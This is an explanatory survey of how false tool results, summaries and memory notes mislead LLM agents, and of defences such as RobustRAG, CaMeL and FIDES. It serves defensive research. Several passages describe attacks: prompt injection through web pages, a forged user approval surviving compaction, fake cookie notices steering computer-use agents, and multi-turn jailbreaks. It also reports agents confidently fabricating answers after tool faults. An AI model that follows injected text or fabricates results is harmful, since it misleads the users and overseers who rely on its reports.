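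Laban and colleagues tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. When an instruction was split into pieces and given over several turns, the models performed 39% worse on average than when they received the complete instruction. When all the pieces came in a single message, the models kept 95% of their performance, so the splitting itself caused little of the drop. For two models, they also tried repeating the earlier pieces. The table gives average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks.

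| What the user sends | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating the earlier ones each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a final message with all of them | 66.5 | 76.6 |

A final message that restates all the pieces contains the same information as sending them all at once, but with the earlier conversation before it, GPT-4o-mini scores 17.9 points lower and GPT-4o 14.3 points lower. Laban and colleagues attribute the losses partly to models relying too heavily on their own earlier wrong answers. The scores measure only how well each conversation went overall, so they don't show how many turns a wrong answer kept its influence. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn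 Conversation*, attribute the same drop instead to a gap between what the user means and what the model infers, rather than to a lack of capability.

If the model's own text lowers its accuracy, removing that text should help. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) reports that leaving the model's earlier messages out of the context recovers much of the lost accuracy. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 relied too much on its earlier replies in about 14% of conversation turns. In one case, the model invented a fact about a novel and carried it through later turns.

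However, removing a wrong statement does not always work. *When History Helps and Hurts* (2026) studied conversations in which the user asks about new media and the model must apply an earlier question to them. Neutralizing the outdated answer in the history lowered accuracy for two of three models. Restating the question worked better. It repaired 12.7% to 35.3% of the test pairs and harmed at most 1.0%. In the grant example, removing the agent's own messages would delete the fourteen-week figure but leave the search result it came from.

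### Noticing the false result

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether agents notice a false result when it arrives, using 1,920 trials on 24 multi-step tasks with simulated tools for jobs such as trading and travel booking. The six models were versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, with and without extended reasoning. In most trials one tool call failed. Some failures produced an error message, and others returned a well-formed wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing. The corruption was random, not hostile. Later calls worked normally and the underlying data stayed correct, so an agent could always check again.

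A judge model then read the tool result and the agent's next message, without being told whether anything had gone wrong. This measures the agent's first response after the corruption.

| Tool result | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 936 | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| Correct result | 306 | 26.8% |

Because agents also reported problems with correct results, 58.8% overstates how often they detected the wrong value. If they would have raised the same false alarms on corrupted results, the true detection rate x satisfies

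$$x + (1-x)\times 0.268 = 0.588,$$

which gives about 44%.

Neither extended reasoning nor an instruction to check results improved fault detection. Models with extended reasoning had a detection rate 9.3 percentage points lower than their counterparts without it. Kraishan also added a line to the prompt for the two Claude models asking the agent to check each result, and detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

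The final outcomes look better but are less informative. After a wrong value, the files, bookings and other data ended in the same state as in a fault-free run 60.4% of the time. Two fault-free runs of the same task agreed only 63.3% of the time, because the models sample their text at random. Detecting a true difference of that size in 80% of experiments would take about 4,400 runs per condition. The measure also misses errors that reach the user without changing any data, such as when an agent reads a wrong date and reports it.

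In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents worked on 30 multi-step tasks with a real file system, a database and a local web server, while a program injected nine types of fault. Correct recovery ranged from 19% to 68%, and agents confidently gave a made-up answer in 6% to 26% of faulted runs. The fabrications began when an agent accepted bad data the first time it saw it, before any retry. Adding a second language model to check claims against the structured tool outputs increased correct recovery and reduced fabrication. An outside check may therefore work when instructing the same agent does not.

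Agents do much better when a tool reports its own failure than when it returns a false result, such as a wrong date, with no sign of error. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) injected tool errors while agents edited files and issues in an isolated copy of GitLab, a platform for software projects. Claude and OpenAI's Sol completed the recoverable cases without recovery advice, but GPT-4o mini needed it. In a follow-up on related tasks, 161 of 192 runs ended correctly with the advice, compared with 142 of 192 with a neutral reminder.

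### From the wrong value to the wrong answer

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measures how often a single false value changes an agent's final answer by running the same tasks with and without it. The agents used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. In the altered run, a program intercepted the agent's first tool call and changed one argument to a plausible wrong one, such as a date shifted by 180 days or Manchester in place of London. The agent received the result of the altered call. It could not prevent the change, but it could notice the wrong result and repeat the call. The substitutions were deliberate but did not adapt to the agent as an attacker would.

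| Pairs of runs | Number | Wrong without the change | Wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,085 | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| Every call in the altered run executed without errors | 376 | 26.3% | 71.0% |

The smaller group is more informative about persistence, because in many of the other runs the agent never executed a tool call. For the same reason, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash showed almost no effect. Error rates for the other five models rose by 24.6 to 36.0 points. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

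Across all pairs, 286 answers went from correct to wrong. In 157 of them, the agent never made the call with the correct argument, and in 39 it declined to answer. A refusal is the less harmful failure, because the user learns that something is missing. Gurram concludes that it was rare for agents in this setup to notice the wrong result and repeat the call correctly.

The estimated effect was 22.0 points when a program scored the runs by recomputing the correct tool results, but only 2.5 points when a panel of three language models judged the same pairs of runs. The judges saw a description of each task without its correct answer, so they could not tell whether a temperature or a date had come from the right call. Agent evaluations that rely on such judges can miss most of the harm from a false tool result.

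### Effects further from the corruption

Neither Kraishan nor Gurram shows how the influence changes between the next message and the end. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied when the false information arrived. They studied deep-research agents, which search for sources over many steps and write a long report. They tested two open-source systems, each with three models, and Gemini Deep Research on 100 research tasks.

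On average, 54.7% of reports adopted the false conclusion when the search results included one false document, and none did without one. Zhu and colleagues wrote the documents to look credible but contain no hidden instructions, as a stand-in for ordinary misinformation online. Five models with access to search had classified every document as misleading, and three of these models also ran the open-source agents. A model can therefore recognise a false document when asked to check it and still adopt its conclusion during a long task.

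When the false document arrived before the research began, 40.5% of reports still adopted its conclusion after a full research run. The share was 44.2% when the document arrived during the research, and it rose sharply when the document arrived just before the agent wrote the final report. Later evidence probably displaces some early errors.

Part of the reason may be that reliable sources do not always contradict a false one. Some of the false conclusions concerned methods or events that do not exist, which reliable sources would not normally mention. A wrong deadline for a real grant is easier to correct, because the funder's page shows the true date.

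In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation in which an agent invests for a fund whose goal is to maximise profit, while messages urge it to put the environment first. They scored drift at each step, roughly as the share of the money in stocks that work against the fund's goal. Starting from a clean context, every model except GPT-4o-mini kept its score near zero for 30 steps.

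Each model then received the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 steps and continued it for 10 more, with ten random seeds per model. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically identified the correct goal but struggled to follow it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the correct goal.

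In a harder version, the agent had to cut emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini ran those 32 steps and the next 10, and then the new model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a drift score of zero within the next 10 steps. The others usually spent new money correctly but did not sell the environmental stocks already in the portfolio. This is indirect persistence through the state of the environment, since erasing the agent's context would not remove the old purchases.

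Agents recovered much better in a second simulation, where they ordered the queue of patients in an emergency room. Under the same kind of takeover, only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount of drift. Menon and colleagues think the simpler task is the main reason. The agents could also reorder the queue without penalty, which made old mistakes easy to undo and probably helped recovery.

These experiments measure the effect at a known distance, but they start from a long record of wrong actions rather than one false result. The pressure to drift also continued after the takeover. In the portfolio test, all seeds for a model started from the same GPT-4o-mini run, so another run might have produced a different ranking.

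### Old values in a long context

Attention has no built-in decay, so the model can give a search result from step 10 as much weight at step 80 as at step 11. Old text may even gain influence. In *Technical Report* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues, who built the portfolio simulation, studied runs of more than 100,000 tokens and found evidence that models become more likely to continue the patterns in their context as it grows.

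A wrong value in the history also shifts answers towards that value. *The Right Source Is Not Enough* (2026) tested two speech models on 3,000 questions, with a history that was either neutral or contained competing values. The competing values lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 78.7% for one model and from 48.2% to 39.7% for the other. A further test kept the history at nine turns but replaced some neutral turns with speech supporting a particular wrong answer. The models' errors shifted towards that answer, so history length alone cannot explain the errors.

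Telling a model to ignore an earlier false value is not reliable. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), three small models were told to answer from their own knowledge and disregard earlier claims. With the full history in context, the most affected model answered 17 of 46 questions falsely, and the others 4 of 34 and 3 of 31. When a neutral exchange replaced the history, none of the three gave a false answer. A user who tells a model to ignore a false date may therefore get less protection than one who starts a new conversation with the correct date.

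### After compaction

Agents usually compact their context well before it is full because, according to *Slipstream* (2026), accuracy falls as the context grows, even when all the relevant information is still there. Compaction would end the effect of a false result if the summary left it out. In the grant example, though, the summary would more likely keep a line such as "Deadline: 14 May", because the whole plan depends on the date. That line would not show where the date came from.

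*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) measured how well summaries keep extra conditions that a user sets for a task. Retention was about 90% for a context of 10,000 tokens and fell as the context grew towards 100,000, while the length of the summary hardly changed. Conditions survived better if they came late in the context or if the user repeated them. If the same holds for facts, the agent's own restatements would make the wrong date more likely to survive, and the true date would be more likely to disappear if it came up only once, in the middle of a long context.

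When its context is compacted, the agent also loses the information it needs to check the false result. In *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 compacted a list of 15,000 web addresses and then had to say whether particular addresses had been on it. It was wrong about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. One date is much easier to keep than 15,000 addresses, but a summary tends to drop the details that would show the date is wrong, such as the year printed on the page.

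*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a tool that checks each summary against the original history before that history is deleted, and removes entries that the history does not support. The paper surveys 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and finds that most ask for decisions and next steps. After compaction, the agent cannot tell a plan that the summarizer wrote from a fact that the environment established. The check would remove an invented line such as "the funder confirmed the deadline", but it would keep 14 May, because the search tool did return that date.

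Hostile text can also survive summarization. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) tested nine coding agents and found that the summary recorded a forged user approval as the user's own in 87–100% of cases for five agents and in none for the other four.

Results on overall performance after compaction are mixed. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) compacted the contexts of successful runs on long tasks partway through and had twelve frontier models finish them. The average success rate was 56.7%, and the best model, Claude Opus 5, reached 68.5%. Some of the failures may be due to ordinary variation between runs, since a model that succeeds once on a task does not always succeed again.

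*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compared five compaction methods for four frontier models on three long-task benchmarks, and none consistently beat the default, in which the agent summarizes its own context. One of the five saved the full original context to a file, so that the agent could look up what the summary had lost. An agent could use that file to recheck a date, but a benchmark without false results cannot show whether it would. The task scores in both studies measure how well agents work after compaction in general and do not isolate the harm from false information that the summary preserves.

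### In persistent memory

Many agents also write notes to a file or database and retrieve the relevant ones in later tasks. A note with the wrong date can then mislead the agent months later, in a conversation that doesn't include the original search. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes between propagation, where an existing error affects what the agent does, and reproduction, where the agent writes a new entry influenced by the error. If the note says "deadline 14 May", the error propagates when the agent uses that date to plan next year's application. It reproduces when the agent adds a rule that this funder's deadlines fall in mid-May, and that rule remains even if someone deletes the original note.

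Reusing a bad record harms an agent's performance even if the agent stores nothing new. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) studied agents that retrieve records of past runs as examples for new ones. After random noise was added to a driving agent's initial memory, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs, although the memory stayed fixed. If the agent also stores its new runs, their errors can spread to later tasks.

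*MemDoctor* (2026) traced injected errors from an agent's memory to its answers. The agent used the model Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and kept a memory of long dialogues that included images. The researchers changed values in its records, with no attacker adapting to the agent. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the changed values were still in memory. The changes raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points compared with unaltered runs, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record.

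The false record raised the failure rate by 68 points when no other record or image supported the correct answer, but by only 10 when one did. This is the clearest evidence here that correct information can outweigh a false record, much as nineteen clean observations can outweigh a corrupted one. In the grant example, a saved email from the funder with the true date could prevent most of the harm if the agent retrieved it along with the wrong note.

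Memory can also go wrong without any false input. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents turned their experience into written lessons and kept revising them. In the clearest case, an agent got worse at the problems its memory came from, because each revision built on earlier mistakes. Stopping the model from rewriting old entries improved the score by 6.8 points. Also hiding those entries while it wrote new ones raised the gain to 26.8 points. This suggests that much of the harm came from old entries shaping new ones, as a false date would.

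Correcting an error therefore means finding every place it has reached. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) separated errors that persist through memory updates from those that persist through the conversation. Memory updates usually contributed more. Repairing the memory worked better than repairing only the conversation, and repairing both removed nearly all of the remaining error.

Even after a memory is corrected, retrieval can return the old value. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) describes cases where the retrieval system ranks outdated evidence above the current value. Suppose the scientist spots the mistake on 1 March and tells the agent the true deadline. The agent has to replace the note, delete any rule based on it and rewrite the schedule. It also has to email the colleague, who still plans to send the budget by 1 May.

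## What can be guaranteed for a language-model agent

The agent planning the grant application went wrong because of one false search result. A useful guarantee for it might be that if at most one tool result in a 200-step run is false, whatever it contains, the schedule and every email give the true deadline in at least 95% of runs. None of the methods below can provide this, but any guarantee for a text agent has to specify the same things: how many tool results can be false, what they can contain, how long the run is, which outputs must be correct, and how often.

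1. Which text may be false, and how much of it. A limit on the size of the error suits a sensor but not a text. Three character edits turn "14 March" into "14 May", while a harmless rewording of the same page can take hundreds. It makes more sense to limit the number of false documents, or to name the sources that an attacker can write to.
2. Whether copies count. The agent copies the date into its reasoning, its schedule, its summary and its notes. A guarantee that assumes clean notes does not apply to the next task that reads them.
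3. How long the run is. An assurance that is good enough for one answer can be nearly worthless over 200 steps.
4. Which property it protects. An agent may be certain never to email a stranger and still send a colleague the wrong date.
5. How probable the property is, and over what. The probability may come from the model's own random sampling or from randomly chosen faults. If it comes from random faults, the guarantee does not cover an attacker who picks the worst one.

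### Answering from each source separately

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model together with the question. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed a defence for the case where a few of those passages are false. Their method, RobustRAG, applies the idea of voting over parts of the input to free text:

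1. The program splits the retrieved passages into groups, in the simplest case one passage each.
2. The model answers the question once per group without seeing the other groups, or replies that it does not know.
3. The program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer.
4. It discards every keyword whose count is below a threshold.
5. The model answers the question again from the remaining keywords alone, without any passages.

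Counting keywords replaces a simple vote because two correct answers rarely use the same words.

The grant deadline, with invented numbers, shows how the certificate works. The threshold for keeping a keyword is the smaller of 3 and 30% of the number of answers other than "I don't know". The search returns ten pages, and an attacker replaces the lowest-ranked one with a false page. Eight of the nine genuine pages lead to answers containing "14 March", two of which also contain "extended", and the ninth leads to "I don't know". The false page adds a ninth answer, so the threshold is 2.7. "14 March" appears in eight answers and is kept, while the false page's "14 May" appears in one and is dropped. "Extended" appears in two, so the attacker can raise its count to three and decide whether it is kept.

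The certifying program therefore has the model answer from both possible keyword sets, with and without "extended", and scores each answer against the correct one. The lower score is guaranteed whatever the false page contains, even if the attacker knows the whole method. If more than 15 keywords are in doubt, there are too many sets to try, so the program treats the question as uncertified.

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. It certified 38% of the answers, while ordinary retrieval certified none. Most of the tests allowed only a few false passages, such as one in ten. In actual attacks, the success rate fell from over 90% to about 10%.

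For longer texts, Xiang and colleagues use another version, which adds up the next-token probabilities from passages the model reads separately. If the top token's lead is too small, the program uses the token the model would have chosen without any passages. The certifier has to follow every token an attacker could cause, so the number of possible texts can grow with each uncertain token.

The method suits single answers because it needs several sources for the same fact. Xiang and colleagues point out that a robust answer is possible only if useful passages outnumber malicious ones. A public deadline may appear on many pages, but a calendar entry, a database record or the content of a file usually has only one source. The steps of an agent's history are not interchangeable either, because step 40 alone does not show what the agent was trying to do.

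The guarantee also weakens when answers build on one another. If a task needs five lookups and each independently has a 38% chance of being certifiable, all five are certifiable less than 1% of the time. Computing the certificate requires the clean passages and the correct answer, so it measures the defence on a benchmark. An agent in the middle of a task has neither, so it cannot use the certificate to check its own answers.

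A certified answer may still have several correct wordings. This does not matter for a single question, but an agent appends the wording to its context, and its next action may depend on that wording. The proof that matching actions lead to matching runs then fails at its first step. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), a study of corrupted training data, identifies the same obstacle within a single text, where changing one token changes the distribution of all later ones.

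Newer work on retrieval still covers only single questions. The default test in *PRA-RAG* (2026) uses eight passages per question and poisons 20% of them, rounded down to one false passage.

### Restricting what untrusted text can influence

Information-flow control, a long-established technique in computer security, tracks where each piece of data came from and limits the actions that untrusted data can influence. It is not designed to make the agent's answer right. In language-model agents, it is mainly used against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read.

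Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) divides the work between two models, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe in *CaMeLoT*. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program, which in the grant example would search for the deadline, extract the date, save a schedule and email the colleague. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the web page and returns the date. An interpreter runs the program and records each value's sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these records and allows or blocks the call.

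A web page that tells the agent to forward the inbox cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model never reads the page. But if the page gives the date as 14 May, the program uses that date even if it is wrong.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system whose planning model chooses one step at a time. FIDES labels each piece of data, for example as "trusted" or "untrusted". Anything computed from both kinds is untrusted, and a model's reply gets the strictest label in its context. Under the basic rule, a consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the tool call and its arguments are trusted.

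With this rule alone, an agent could take no consequential action after reading one untrusted web page. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool or use an isolated model to extract something from it. If the plan depends on the content, the planning model can request an answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no.

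The labels stay attached to a false result for as long as the agent runs, and they spread to the model's replies and to anything a tool writes based on untrusted data. In the grant example, the schedule would also carry the untrusted label if the file store keeps labels. Neither per-step certificates nor RobustRAG can track a false value this far.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. They counted 152 cases in which an ordinary GPT-4o agent without policy checks carried out the attacker's goal. With the checks on, neither that agent nor FIDES ever did. The table gives the percentage of user tasks completed when nobody attacked.

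| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

The gap between 84.3% and 50.0% is partly due to the model. GPT-4o often confused variable names, and with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 points. Both models are old, so current ones might do better. But the rule itself also causes part of the loss, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rule forbids.

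### Safe actions and wrong answers

A label records where a value came from, so a value from a trusted source can still be wrong. If the funder's database contained a mistyped date and the engineer had labelled that database trusted, FIDES would let the wrong date influence any action.

False values from untrusted sources can also pass a policy check. Costa and colleagues describe a policy that requires a trusted recipient for a message but allows untrusted content in the body. This policy would allow the email asking the colleague for a budget by 1 May. A stricter policy that requires trusted content too would block this incorrect email, but it would also block a correct one based on the same website. In a similar case they give, a user wants a summary of recent emails, and one of the emails instructs the isolated model to return an empty summary.

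The count of zero successful attacks leaves out errors of this kind. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks on FIDES still succeeded with the checks on, and 20 succeeded on the ordinary agent. Costa and colleagues discounted such cases after reading them, partly because some attacks change a text without changing which tools the agent calls. Excluding those attacks is a reasonable way to define prompt injection, but the altered text alone may harm a user who relies on it.

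Each yes-or-no answer gives untrusted text one bit of influence over the plan. The label for these answers records only their data type, and combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so the label doesn't track how many answers the agent has used. After 20 answers, an attacker who controlled the text could in principle have steered the agent along any of about a million paths. A policy for long runs would need to count the answers separately.

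*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports a practical version of this problem in agents that operate a computer through its screen. A privileged model writes the whole plan in advance, with branches for every situation it expects, such as a cookie notice that needs closing. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

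Injected instructions could not add an action to these plans. But a fake cookie notice in an advertisement could deceive the model that reads the screen, and the agent then followed a branch the plan allowed and clicked through to the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Policies on individual actions are hard to apply here, because a click at a given screen position may close a notice or delete a file. They conclude that any defence against such false readings will be probabilistic.

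The formal guarantees are also narrow. Costa and colleagues prove that the planning loop does not copy confidential data directly to places where an outsider can read it, but an outsider may still learn something about the data from which tools the agent calls. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists a machine-checked theorem about secrets among the steps still needed for CaMeL, and warns that the timing of actions can leak information even under strong controls.

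CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues add rules for the whole run, which a program checks against the plan before any tool runs. For example, if the quarantined model has named a computer to disconnect from the network, the agent must call a tool that confirms it is the right computer before disconnecting it. An analogous rule for the grant would require the agent to look up the deadline a second time before emailing the colleague. The checker treats a loop as if it might run any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans. It can prove that the second lookup comes before the email on every path through the plan, but not that the second page is correct.

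### Robustness over a distribution of perturbations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, define robustness statistically. They change an agent by a random perturbation ξ of size at most δ, drawn from a stated distribution. Write J(ξ) for the changed agent's average reward and $\bar J$ for the mean of J(ξ) over all perturbations. The agent is probabilistically robust if

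$$\Pr_{\xi}\big(J(\xi) \ge \bar J - \epsilon\big) \ge 1 - \beta.$$

With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05, at most 5% of perturbations may push the success rate more than 10 percentage points below the mean.

The mean in this definition is the perturbed agents' average performance, not the intact agent's performance. An agent whose success rate dropped from 60% to 5% under every perturbation would satisfy the definition, because all its perturbed versions perform equally badly. A guarantee for users would also have to include the value of $\bar J$, or replace it with a fixed minimum.

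The perturbations are changes to the network itself, such as noise in its internal activations, removed parts, or lower numerical precision, while the text the agent reads stays correct. The definition would also cover false text if ξ specified which tool result is false, at which step, and what it contains. An engineer would then have to choose a distribution of such faults, with the same limits as for the transformer controller.

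Wang and colleagues prove that any policy an idealized sequence of training updates settles towards is robust in this sense, under two conditions. The initial policy's reward must vary little between perturbations, and at each update the average improvement must be large compared with how much the improvement varies between perturbations. They do not prove that the agents they trained are robust.

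These conditions are very demanding. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the initial policy's reward may have a standard deviation of at most about 0.006 across perturbations, excluding a small share of them. Each update must then be certain to improve the average reward by at least 447 times the standard deviation of the improvement. An initial policy that meets the first condition is already robust by the definition, so the theorem shows that such updates preserve robustness while the average reward rises, not that they create it.

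The actual training method, SPrPO, is based on the theorem but doesn't check whether the theorem's conditions hold. It adds noise to the network during training, with less noise in the parts that affect the result most, and estimates the quantities it needs from one batch of runs. The evidence that it works is experimental. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, removing 20% of the channels in certain layers cut the success rate from 57.0% to 2.3% after ordinary training and from 60.0% to 12.4% after SPrPO. Reducing the precision to six bits cut the success rate to 45.2% after ordinary training and 55.7% after SPrPO.

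The table checks RobustRAG, FIDES and the definition of probabilistic robustness against the five points that a guarantee must specify.

| | RobustRAG | FIDES | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| False text allowed | a few passages per question, with any content | anything from sources labelled untrusted | none, since the perturbations change the network |
| Copies in summaries and notes | not covered | covered while the labels stay attached | not covered |
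| Length | one answer | any | one episode, at most 50 steps in the tests |
| Property | a minimum quality of the answer | no forbidden tool call | reward close to the perturbed average |
| Probability | certain for certified questions | certain if the labels are right | at least 1 − β by definition, but unproved for the trained agents |

### How assurance decays over a run

Suppose a method could guarantee that each step of an agent is correct with probability 0.99, independently of all other steps. A run of 200 steps would then be entirely correct with probability

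$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13.$$

| Probability per step | 20 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

To have a 95% chance of completing 200 steps without an error, the agent must average no more than about one error in 3,900 steps. A run can still succeed if the agent notices and corrects an error, so 95% is the chance of an error-free run, not of a good result.

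Independence is a poor assumption for an agent that rereads its own history, because a false result in the context can cause errors at many steps in a row. Without independence, whether 0.13 is too low or too high depends on how the 0.99 was measured.

If the 0.99 is an average over the steps of long runs, the product is probably too pessimistic. Suppose 1% of steps are wrong and each error lasts 20 steps on average. New errors then begin about once in 2,000 steps, and a stretch of 200 steps is free of errors with probability about 0.90. The number of wrong steps is the same as if errors were independent, but they are concentrated in long stretches within fewer runs.

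If the 0.99 comes from short tests with clean contexts, the product can be far too high. In the grant example, the false search result stayed in the context for 70 steps. If each of those steps were correct with probability 0.95 and the other 130 with probability 0.99, the whole run would be correct with probability 0.007.

If each step of a 200-step run is correct in 99% of runs, the share of runs that are entirely correct could be anywhere from 0 to 99%. It is 0 if every run has exactly two wrong steps at random places, and 99% if 1% of runs are wrong from start to finish and the rest are perfect. To calculate this share without assuming that steps are independent, testers can multiply together each step's probability of being correct given that all earlier steps were. They would have to measure these probabilities in the contexts that real runs produce, including any false text.

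Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, study users who try to draw harmful content out of a model over several turns. They avoid the assumption by using the lowest probability, over all safe states a conversation can reach, that the model stays safe in the next turn. If this probability is at least p, the model stays safe for k turns with probability at least $p^k$. At p = 0.95, this bound is 0.60 after ten turns and 0.08 after fifty. They also prove that the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because in some systems the probability of staying safe for k turns is exactly $p^k$.

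For GPT-4o, this product was 0.44 after five turns and 0.20 after ten. At the same rate, it would be practically zero after 200. In tests with a gradually escalating attack, the model stayed safe in 78% of five-turn conversations and 62% of ten-turn ones.

Liu and colleagues' main contribution is a tighter bound, but part of the argument for it is flawed. The bound replaces p with the probability that the conversation stays safe and also keeps most of its distance from unsafe states. This probability cannot be higher than p, since every turn that meets both conditions also meets the first. In their figures for LLaMA-2, however, it is slightly higher than p, 0.79 against 0.78, which can only come from estimating the two separately.

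Even p is an estimate here. Liu and colleagues sampled around clusters of safe conversations, which they say may not include the states an attacker would reach. The certificate also covers only about five character edits per message. Changing 14 March to 14 May is within that limit, but the guarantee concerns harmful content, so it does not apply to a wrong date.

Another approach bounds the risk of the whole run. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) describes a filter that sits between an agent and its tools. An engineer builds the filter from logs of earlier runs, without training a model, and sets a maximum probability of an unsafe, irreversible outcome within a task of limited length. The bound holds, with a chosen confidence, for every agent whose actions the filter admits. The tests used one filter, built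 from a scripted agent's logs, for that agent and three language models.

The bound should still hold for an agent misled by a false result, since for this purpose it is like any other agent. This assumes that the tools behave as they did in the logs and that the filter has access to the true state of the environment. If the filter got the deadline from the same false search result, it would presumably allow the wrong email.

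### Resets, deletions and the origin of summaries

Resetting the context ends direct persistence, as compaction does. But if each step still fails 1% of the time, a reset does not improve the figure of 0.13 unless it is combined with a check.

Suppose an agent works in ten segments of 20 steps and starts each with a clean context. After each segment, a program checks the result, and the agent undoes and repeats the segment if the program finds an error. A segment is free of errors with probability 0.82. If the check finds 90% of faulty segments and never rejects a good one, the finished run is correct with probability about 0.80. If it finds only 44%, about the share of wrong values that the agents in Kraishan's trials noticed, the probability is 0.31. The calculation assumes that errors in different segments are independent, so the check must not rely on the same false page as the agent.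 It also assumes that the agent can undo its actions, which it cannot do with a sent email.

Deleting suspect text is harder to turn into a guarantee because copies of it can remain. The labels in FIDES would in principle identify every copy, but if the planning model itself had read the search result at step 10, everything it wrote afterwards would be labelled untrusted, and deleting all of that would mean going back to step 9. Costa and colleagues mention a more selective approach that works out which messages actually influenced a reply and regenerates the reply from those alone.

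Deletion is much easier if the planning model never saw the text. In CaMeL, the date is a single value, and the interpreter keeps a graph of which later values depend on it. A program could replace 14 May with 14 March, rerun the calls that used the date and list the messages already sent. Neither Costa and colleagues nor Nikolaou and colleagues tested this kind of repair.

Summarizing breaks the chain unless the labels are kept. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, rewriting the memory kept a claim but dropped the source's limits on how it could be used. Storing a label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions. The same paper cites a test in which compaction kept only 17% of the user's constraints on average, while copying them out in a separate step preserved most.

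If FIDES's rules are applied strictly, a summary of a mixed context is entirely untrusted, because the model that wrote it has read untrusted text. The agent could then no longer take consequential actions after the first compaction. To avoid this, the program could summarize trusted and untrusted text separately. If a model instead decided line by line what to trust, the guarantee would depend on the model's judgement, which the labels are supposed to replace.

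Some of the problem disappears if the program doesn't summarize the history. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, agents that replaced old tool results with placeholders solved as many software tasks as agents that summarized them, at a lower cost. A placeholder removes the false search result without producing a new sentence that repeats it, but the agent's own reasoning, which mentions the fourteen weeks, would remain.

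Tracking origins also lets an agent count independent sources instead of mentions. By step 80, the grant agent's context may mention 14 May ten times, all from one search. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026) describes a scheme for agents that manage databases and servers, in which an action needs evidence from several independent sources, regardless of how many agents agree or how often the conversation repeats a claim. Under such a rule, the grant agent would need a second source before emailing the colleague. Establishing that two websites are independent would be difficult, since one may have copied its date from the other.
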